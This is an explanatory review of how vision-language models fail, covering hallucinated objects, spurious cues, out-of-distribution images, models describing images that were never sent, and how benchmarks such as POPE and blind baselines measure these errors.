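# Failure modes of large vision models: hallucinated objects, spurious correlations and out-of-distribution errors

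## What vision-language models are and the three ways they fail

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can answer a question about a photograph, such as "Is there a fire hydrant in this picture?", write a caption, read a receipt or explain a chart. Developers build these models into visual assistants, document readers, medical tools and robots. Their replies are fluent whether or not they are right. Researchers have documented three kinds of confident error: the models report objects that are absent from the image, they rely on cues that merely accompany what they are asked to identify, and they do worse on images unlike those they were trained on.

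### From image to answer

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical vision-language model into a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns pixels into lists of numbers, the connector converts those lists into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the answer.

The encoder begins by cutting the image into small squares called patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can classify images if it receives the patches in a row, as it would receive the words of a sentence. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels on a side, yields

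N = HW / P²

patches. The encoder multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix, which gives one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, and adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. The row then passes through many layers in which every patch can draw information from every other. By the end, the numbers for a patch of asphalt also reflect what stands around it.

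Most models shorten this row before the language model processes it, because long inputs take more computation. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering a block of 56 × 56 pixels. Gemma 4 works in much the same way, and a worked example in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reduces 72 patches to 8 tokens. A small or distant object may therefore occupy only a fraction of one token.

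The connecting part can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, used a single learned matrix that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. After that step, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the model Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens sit in the language model's input like any other tokens. The language model then writes its answer one word (strictly, one word or piece of a word) at a time. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁, t₂, … for the text, the probability of the text is

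p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v).

Each new word therefore depends on both the image and the words before it, but the formula doesn't fix how much weight each gets. The question, the scene or the model's training may make a particular next word very probable before the model uses any evidence for the object itself. That probability is the model's prior.

Developers usually start from an existing encoder and language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team first froze both and trained only the connecting part, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. It then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. This modular approach also works at very large scale. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues linked the vision encoder of one large model, Kimi K2.6,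 to the language models GLM 5.2 and 5.3 by training a connecting part of only 50 million parameters. "Native" models, described in *From Pixels to Words* (2026), drop the separate encoder and learn from pixels and words in one network. Part of a single network may still act as an encoder, however. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that the early and middle layers of Gemma 4 12B behave like an implicit one.

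### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

Many vision encoders come from CLIP, a system OpenAI published in 2021, and many tests use CLIP itself. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that both produce vectors in the same space.

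Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. For every image i and every text j in the batch, the system computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It converts the similarities into a probability that image i belongs with text j:

p(j | i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ),

where τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Training then raises the probability of the true text for each image and, by the same formula turned round, of the true image for each text. This pulls the N real pairs together and pushes the N² − N false pairings apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which makes over a billion pairings at each step.

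They first tried to train the model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned too slowly. Matching images with captions proved enough for a surprising number of tasks. To classify a photograph, one writes a short caption for each candidate class and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Using this method, called "zero-shot" classification, CLIP equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It did so without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs on which ResNet-50 was trained.

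Gemma 3 uses SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. Qwen3-VL uses its successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), which adds captioning and the prediction of hidden parts of the image to the matching task. The additions make sense because matching alone rewards any property of an image that helps to pick the right caption out of the batch. If most photographs with "hydrant" in the caption also show a street, the street helps, and the matching loss has no term that separates the hydrant from the street.

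### Object hallucination, spurious correlation and unfamiliar images

Object hallucination means saying that an object is in an image when it is not. The term comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, by Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018). In one example, a captioning model described a woman on the phone as sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. Depending on the system they tested, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on a standard test set named at least one absent object, by a measure they called CHAIR.

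Another of their captions read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", again without a fork in the picture. To trace such errors, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For this picture, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. In general, the captioning systems that hallucinated more made errors like those of the word model. These systems were small by present standards, and their error rates don't apply to current models, but a language model that conditions on its own earlier words could still make the same kind of error.

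A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most of the training examples but fails for some of the cases that matter. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine. A model asked about the weather may answer that it is raining. The umbrella is a spurious cue because it often accompanies rain but isn't part of it. It is still evidence of rain, and the mistake is to give it more weight than the sunlight.

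An image is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the model's training data. Wildlife cameras are a clear example because each one stays in one place and its background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on animal photographs from some cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs from those cameras and from others in the same region. The mix of species was similar, but the error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but a gap remained, so the background is probably not the whole explanation.

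These failures overlap because a model that relies on a spurious cue can hallucinate an object when the cue is present and miss a real one when the cue is absent. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorts images by whether the object and the cue are present. For fire hydrants, the cue is a street. Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised a hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

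The hydrant in the warehouse is probably also out of distribution. The empty street is a very common scene, so a model can hallucinate even on a familiar kind of image. An out-of-distribution error does not have to involve this kind of cue. Blur and noise can cause recognition errors while the scene stays the same, and ImageNet-C tests models on images degraded in these ways. The cue for the fork may well have been in the sentence.

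### Cows, waterbirds and shortcuts

Concern about such errors predates vision-language models. Beery and colleagues reported that a commercial labelling service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, the service's five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in a controlled experiment. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, a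 hair-colour classifier scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Both classifiers had fitted practically every training image, including the rare ones, but did not generalise from those rare examples.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that work on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes move. No test that keeps the arrangement can show which of the two the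 network has learned, which is why it is so hard to separate the study of spurious cues from the study of unfamiliar images.

Waterbirds and CelebA are now mainly of historical interest. Hosseini and colleagues note that the datasets suit classifiers trained end to end on the skewed data but don't challenge a vision-language model that answers without such training. Yang and colleagues call these settings contrived for testing vision-language models and look instead for spurious cues in ordinary questions about ordinary pictures.

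### Counting the errors

The simplest way to measure any of this is to ask whether an object is present and to count the answers, as in POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions from 2023. Suppose an evaluator asks a model "Is there a dog in the image?" about 100 pictures with a dog and 100 without one, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Dog present | Dog absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 90 hits | 20 false alarms |
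| Model answers "no" | 10 misses | 80 correct rejections |

The usual measures follow from the four counts:

- Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all questions = 170/200 = 85%
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 90/110 ≈ 82%
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 90/100 = 90%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 86%
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 20/100 = 20%

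Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the real dogs that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Hosseini and colleagues use "perception accuracy" for recall and "hallucination rate" for the false-alarm rate.

Any single measure can mislead on its own. A model that answers "yes" to every question, an extreme case of yes bias, has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67% on this test, even though it ignores the pictures. Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If the evaluator adds 800 more pictures without a dog and the model's behavior doesn't change, false alarms rise from 20 to 180 and precision falls from 82% to 33%, while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

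### Whether the errors are inherent

An error is inherent if it follows from how a model is built and trained, so that larger models and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Errors from relying on context may be inherent, because learning to match captions and predict the next word rewards the use of any information that helps, including context. Grazing cows usually do stand on grass, and another billion photographs will mostly show them there. Geirhos and colleagues argued on such grounds that shortcuts do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

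But this argument shows only that an incentive exists, not how large it is. A model that already recognises hydrants well gains little from using the street as a cue. A prior is also not a defect in itself, since the surroundings may be the best evidence available in a dark or blurred picture.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, put the question in a form that one can measure. They tested 26 open models, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on detailed high-resolution images, and fitted the share of wrong answers L with

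L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is here the size of the language model and R the number of visual tokens. The last two terms shrink as N and R grow. The first, e∞, is a floor that remains. Following each question through each of five model series, they found that about 31% of these cases stayed below 20% accuracy on average over all the sizes tested, while 49% fell in a middle range where most of the gains from scale occurred. The floor also varied a great deal with the task. For most kinds of scene it was close to zero when the task was to identify an object, and it reached 0.78 for reasoning about aerial and satellite pictures.

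These were multiple-choice questions about fine detail, so the figures do not carry over directly to absent hydrants or misleading umbrellas. The fitted floor is also an extrapolation from two families of open models, and a different design or training method might lower it. It is still useful to separate the floor from the terms that shrink, though how much each contributes to the error in each of the three failures remains an open question.

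## Checking that a test needs the image at all

An error rate is a poor measure of vision if a test's answers don't depend on the image, so an evaluator should run the whole test without images before counting hallucinated objects. The model's score on that run is the blind baseline. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with the images and 78% without them, its 80% is hardly evidence that it uses the images. The check takes little extra work because the questions and scoring stay the same.

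The invented dog test in the previous section does need its images. Its question never changes and half of its pictures contain a dog, so a model without the pictures can score no more than 50% on average. Most published tests contain many different questions, and a model can sometimes work out the answer from the wording or the answer options alone.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, cite studies from 2017 and 2018, early in the history of visual question answering, which found that models often relied on language priors and quirks of the dataset instead of visual evidence. If nearly every banana in a dataset is yellow, a model can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the image. The language models inside today's systems contain far more information about everyday objects and published tests, which could help them answer more questions this way.

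### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested what current models do when an image is missing and the prompt doesn't say so. The researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, with ten in each of 20 categories ranging from radiology to licence plates and circuit diagrams. Every question asks about an image ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), but no image is provided. They sent the questions to versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude without further instructions, then used GPT-5 to check each response for any mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate, which is the share of responses with neither, was above 60% on average.

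The invented details were often very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a histology slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each describing the matching textbook features. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage, in which the model makes up the input itself, from ordinary hallucination, in which it adds a false detail to a real input.

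How often this happens depends a good deal on the prompt. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage. That line is a false statement by the user, so an error based on it is partly excusable. The judge could also overcount, because it looked for an admission that the image was missing and did not check whether the response described anything visual.

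Asadi and colleagues used the same false line in an experiment on medical diagnoses. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, without supplying one, 200 times each for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram, a pathology slide and a skin mole. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Some skew towards disease is to be expected, because people tend to publish and ask about scans that show something abnormal. The skew is still dangerous in clinical software, where a failed upload could leave a model with a record of one attachment and no picture.

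Ordinary training does little to prevent this, as Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show with a short derivation. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest average loss that a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the image and H(A | Q) if it ignores it. The penalty for ignoring every image is therefore

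H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information the image adds for someone who already knows the question. Where questions nearly give away their answers, the penalty is close to zero. Training examples also always come with the right image, so the loss places no constraint on what the model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it fills the gap with the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question.

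They then trained ten open models to also refuse blank and wrong images. Mirages fell from 45–88% of such inputs to 3–18%, but the training also made one of the models wrongly refuse 3.5–25% of valid images, depending on the run. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from gaps in the training data rather than from the architecture.

### What a blind score is worth

A mirage rate describes a model's behaviour. For the quality of a test, Asadi and colleagues use the mirage score:

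mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when tested without the images on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones toward the upper end. The study concludes that the text alone is enough to answer most questions in such tests.

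This ratio exaggerates, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them on questions with four options. The mirage score is 60/80 = 75%. But a model that guesses at random would get 25%, so only what lies above 25% is evidence of anything. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level c from both scores:

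ρ = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

In the example, ρ = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 64%. The correction can make a much larger difference. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues found similar raw ratios of 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

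Asadi and colleagues also give raw counts for some of their tests, so the same correction is possible for those. MicroVQA, on microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM, on expert medical knowledge, both offer five options per question, so random guessing would average 20%.

| Test and model | With images | Without images | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
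| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best scores with images and the worst without them. It may make more use of the images, or it may more often decline to answer when there are none. Its counts don't fit the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run.

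Chance may also explain part of the high medical figures. VQA-RAD, another of the medical benchmarks, consists here of 430 yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%. If a model scored 75% with the images, random guessing without them would give a mirage score of 67%.

The correction removes only the effect of lucky guesses, so corrected ratios above 50% still mean that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got a large share of their answers from the text. The severity of the problem varies. Ahmed and colleagues ran five commercial models on ten kinds of material, from pathology to documents and video frames, and found that the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

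### Clues in the wording and leaked questions

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from text alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model without a vision encoder, on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a very large multiple-choice dataset, with all the images removed. On held-out test questions, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to findings on the X-rays.

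The model must have learned regularities that the training and test questions share, such as which findings are common and which wrong options are implausible. This is the star-and-moon problem from the previous section, except that the model relies on phrasing instead of position. The test is unlikely to have leaked into the model's original training data, since Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, because they had presumably not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, but it does show that outscoring them on this test does not prove skill in reading X-rays.

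Leakage is a real possibility for the frontier models, because public benchmark questions and answers end up on the web pages from which developers collect training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests the model had learned something about these particular datasets, though that could be their general style or the test items themselves.

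Benchmark designers have tried to screen out questions that need no image, often by asking a model to guess without it, but this may catch too few. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. They suspect that a model that answers as if it had an image draws on associations that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from one model and the note changed the instructions in other ways, for instance by asking for a reason. Either way, an evaluator should remove only the image and leave the prompt unchanged.

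Screening also goes out of date. MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models in the table above correctly answered between 45% and 50% of its questions without images.

### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose to clean existing benchmarks afresh for each comparison. Their procedure, B-Clean, works as follows:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the full benchmark without images, and list the questions that each answers correctly.
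2. Remove every question that appears on at least one list.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run all the models, with images, on what is left.

They applied it, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the models still scored 67–73% on the remaining questions. On MicroVQA, their scores fell from 61.5–68.8% to 15.4–23.2%, about the level of random guessing. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

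The B-Clean procedure itself lowers the scores, so low scores don't show that these models see nothing useful in microscope images. One reason is that it discards questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that all three are wrong is (4/5)³, or 51%, so B-Clean would discard about half of the questions that require the image.

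B-Clean discarded much of the useful evidence in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly with images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. About 37 of these are among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. B-Clean removed the other 148 or more because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image. Random variation between runs may explain some of the 185, but hardly all.

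The remaining questions are also a biased sample. They were kept because every model, given only the text, answered them wrongly or not at all, so many of them probably have misleading wording. A model can then score well by going against the wording, without using the image. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) shows this in tests on video and speech, with 620 clips chosen because their words point to the wrong answer. Reversing a text-only model's answers solved 94.4% of these clips without using picture or sound, and 0.7% of the other clips. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating B-Clean scores as absolute. Reporting scores with and without images side by side on the full test loses less information.

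### Results for newer models

It is hard to say whether models have become better at detecting a missing image, because the results go up and down. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and found that its model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate was about 34% for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2 it was 54%, or 88.8% when the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as answering only with an integer. OpenAI says this is because the model prioritized the formatting rule over the option to abstain.

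Miah and colleagues tested 14 models, including some released since the Stanford study, and gave them blank or unrelated images instead of no image. They report mirage rates of 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. These rates are shares of all inputs, including the quarter that had the correct image. Among only the inputs that called for a refusal, the rates are about 76%, 92% and 97%. The judge checked only for expressed uncertainty, so a confident and correct remark that the picture showed something else could count as a mirage.

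The rates dropped when the prompt included an instruction to state whether the image was related to the question. On the original scale, Opus 4.8 fell sharply to 11.5% and GPT-5.4 to 17.7%, while Llama 3.2 fell only from 74.7% to 59.6%. The stronger models can evidently recognise most wrong images, but they don't flag them by default.

Accuracy without images need not fall as models improve, since a more knowledgeable model should guess better. In *HumanVQA* (2026), the models scored between 49% and 60% without images and between 57% and 94% with them. GPT-6 Luna scored 54.3% without and 88.4% with. Most of the difference between models thus appeared only when they were given the images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 28 models on 1,116 science questions. Average accuracy was 35.5% with images and 21.0% without, and removing the images shrank the gap between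 the best and worst model from 38.6 to 18.5 points. Only 9.2% of the responses without images mentioned that something was missing.

### Whether a model uses the image it has

A model with a high blind score could have answered without the image, but it may still use the image when there is one. Someone who would guess that a banana is yellow can still look at a green one and say "green". Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

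To find out whether a model uses the image, an evaluator has to change the image, keep the question the same and check whether the answer changes. In *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English test of whether a caption takes its picture out of context, a classifier that combined an image network with a text network scored about as well as the text network alone. Swapping the test images or blacking them out changed at most one of 228 predictions, which showed that the classifier was ignoring its images.

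Ye and colleagues build the image swap into their test. Each item asks the same question about two images, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. The lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one image and (6, −1) in the other. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, so a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows scores zero. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had kept so much of its MathVerse accuracy without images, solved 45.5% of the pairs in a task of this kind, so it can use an image when the question requires it.

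In the same work, Ye and colleagues trained this model further on geometry problems, replacing every image with a grey canvas. When tested with real images, it improved about half as much as a model trained on the real ones. At 7 billion parameters, training on grey canvases produced 78% of the gain from training on real images. A model's score on an image benchmark can therefore improve through training that teaches it nothing about images.

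Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked inside two open models for signs of mirages in responses to questions that did come with an image. They also asked each question without the image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the original response mirage-like, and if it objected to the missing image, they labelled the original response non-mirage-like. They then rephrased the questions and kept pairs in which the same image led to one response of each kind, so that the topic could not reveal the label.

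They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. The basic probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. On VQA-RAD it was right 75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%. On MedXpertQA the advantage for Ovis almost vanished, at 68% against 67%. Probes trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image did far better on VQA-RAD, at 97% and 96%. But the labels themselves came from comparing those two responses, so these probes may largely have recovered the labelling rule.

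The label has the same problem as the banana example. If a model would answer "yellow" without the image and also uses the image to answer "yellow", the two answers match and the rule classifies the response as mirage-like. The activations may therefore reflect how predictable the answer was rather than whether the model neglected the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also suspect that mirages arise in two ways, with the model either answering straight from the text or forming something like an internal picture and answering from that. To see how much the text helps, they measured how much the question raises the log-probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis the average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, so on average the text made the right answer less likely on the radiology questions. Mirages were still common there, so they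 think internal pictures play a part. This is a hypothesis, and testing it would mean altering the model's internal states to see whether its answers change. If they are right, removing textual clues from benchmarks will not prevent the mirages that come from internal pictures.

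## Measuring hallucinated objects with yes-or-no questions

If a test's questions can't be answered without its images, the most direct way to measure object hallucination is to ask about absent objects and count how often the model answers "yes". The result depends heavily on which absent objects the evaluator picks. For example, a model may never answer "yes" when asked about a giraffe in a dining room, but still do so when asked about a fork that isn't there.

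### The POPE procedure

The standard yes-or-no test is POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). Before it, researchers mostly counted the absent objects named in captions, and the count changed with the wording of the request. When Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA for a short caption, 10.5% of the objects it named were absent from the image, compared with 18.8% when they asked for a brief description. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for such variation, and their answers are easy to score.

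POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked every object of 80 everyday kinds. For each photograph, the evaluator asks six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects that the annotators marked, so the right answer is "yes". The other three are about absent objects, which the evaluator can choose in three ways:

- at random, from the kinds that the annotators did not mark in the image;
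- by frequency, taking the most common kinds in the whole collection that this image lacks;
- by co-occurrence, taking the kinds that most often appear with the objects in this image but are missing from it.

Each method produces a set of 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". The "yes" questions are the same in all three sets, so a difference in a model's score between the sets comes from how often it wrongly answers "yes".

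Li, Du and colleagues based these methods on errors they had found in captions. For the four models they analysed, 42–55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most common kinds in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56–66% belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with one. The models seemed to hallucinate objects that were likely to be present, as one would expect if they relied on a prior.

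Choosing the absent objects at random also means a model could score above 50% without seeing the images. People and chairs appear in a great many COCO photographs and toasters in very few, so the model could answer "yes" for common objects and "no" for rare ones. Choosing the absent objects by frequency removes this advantage.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, give full counts for 17 open models. These are the counts for InternVL2.5-26B, which has 26 billion parameters:

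| Absent objects chosen | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,402 | 98 | 60 | 1,440 | 94.7% |
| By frequency | 1,402 | 98 | 229 | 1,271 | 89.6% |
| By co-occurrence | 1,402 | 98 | 361 | 1,139 | 85.9% |

The false-alarm rate rises from 4% with random objects to 24% with co-occurring ones. Hits and misses stay the same, so the extra false alarms alone lower F1 from 94.7% to 85.9%.

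POPE is still in use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions about images from COCO and two other collections. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE alongside a new set of questions about 20 kinds of object.

### Yes bias

The first POPE results showed an extreme yes bias. Of the five models that Li, Du and colleagues tested, three answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. One of them, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in two of the sets, which gives an F1 of 66.7% on a balanced test. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, had an F1 of 89.3% with random objects and 78.5% with co-occurring ones.

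Two other measures make it easier to spot a model that always gives the same answer. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers. A model that always answers "yes" scores 33.3% on a balanced test. The harmonic mean of recall and the correct-rejection rate is zero for any model that always gives the same answer.

Yes bias also weakens one of the original arguments for POPE. To show that the test is stable, Li, Du and colleagues put the questions to LLaVA in four wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, and a model that does this scores about the same whatever the wording. Their comparison of POPE answers with captions is better evidence, because it used the two models with more balanced answers. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and MiniGPT-4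 answered "no" for 1,445, of which 5 appeared in its captions. At least for these models, the short answers agreed with the captions.

Milder bias is harder to see, because a model with many false alarms can have about the same F1 as one with many misses. On the co-occurrence set, InternVL2.5-26B scored 85.9% with 361 false alarms and 98 misses. PaliGemma2-3B, a much smaller model from Google, scored 86.6% with 64 false alarms and 305 misses. Which model is better depends on whether a false alarm or a miss does more harm.

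A model in effect answers "yes" when it gives that word a higher probability than "no". Moving this threshold trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse, without making the model better at telling present objects from absent ones, so an evaluator needs to report both rates. Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. In the newer set of questions about 20 kinds of object, each image comes with questions about one present object and three absent ones, so a model that always answers "no" would be right 75% of the time.

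### Wrong labels

POPE takes its reference answers from the COCO annotations, some of which are wrong. For RePOPE, two people rechecked all 500 images and agreed on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. They found that 9.3% of POPE's "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Other cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

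Errors were rarer among the "no" questions, at 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Only 0.3% of the randomly chosen objects that were supposedly absent were in the picture, compared with 2.2% of the co-occurring ones. Objects that usually belong in a scene are more likely to be there unnoticed, like the thin stripe of carrot that the annotators overlooked in a coleslaw.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored the 17 models again. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place by average F1 over the three sets, even though its score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%, because other models gained more. Ovis2-4B rose from 89.9% to 94.2% and took first place, and PaliGemma2-3B moved from fourteenth to fourth. Under the original labels, cautious models had lost points for correctly answering that an object was absent.

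With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B's misses on the random set dropped from 98 to 9, so at least 89 of the original 98 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Its false alarms on that set rose from 60 to 111, because it had answered "yes" to many look-alikes, such as the scooter, and these answers were counted as correct under POPE's original labels. On the co-occurrence set, false alarms fell from 361 to 317. The corrected false-alarm rates are about 7% on the random set and 21% on the co-occurrence set, so co-occurring objects still triple the rate, but the original labels made the effect look twice as large.

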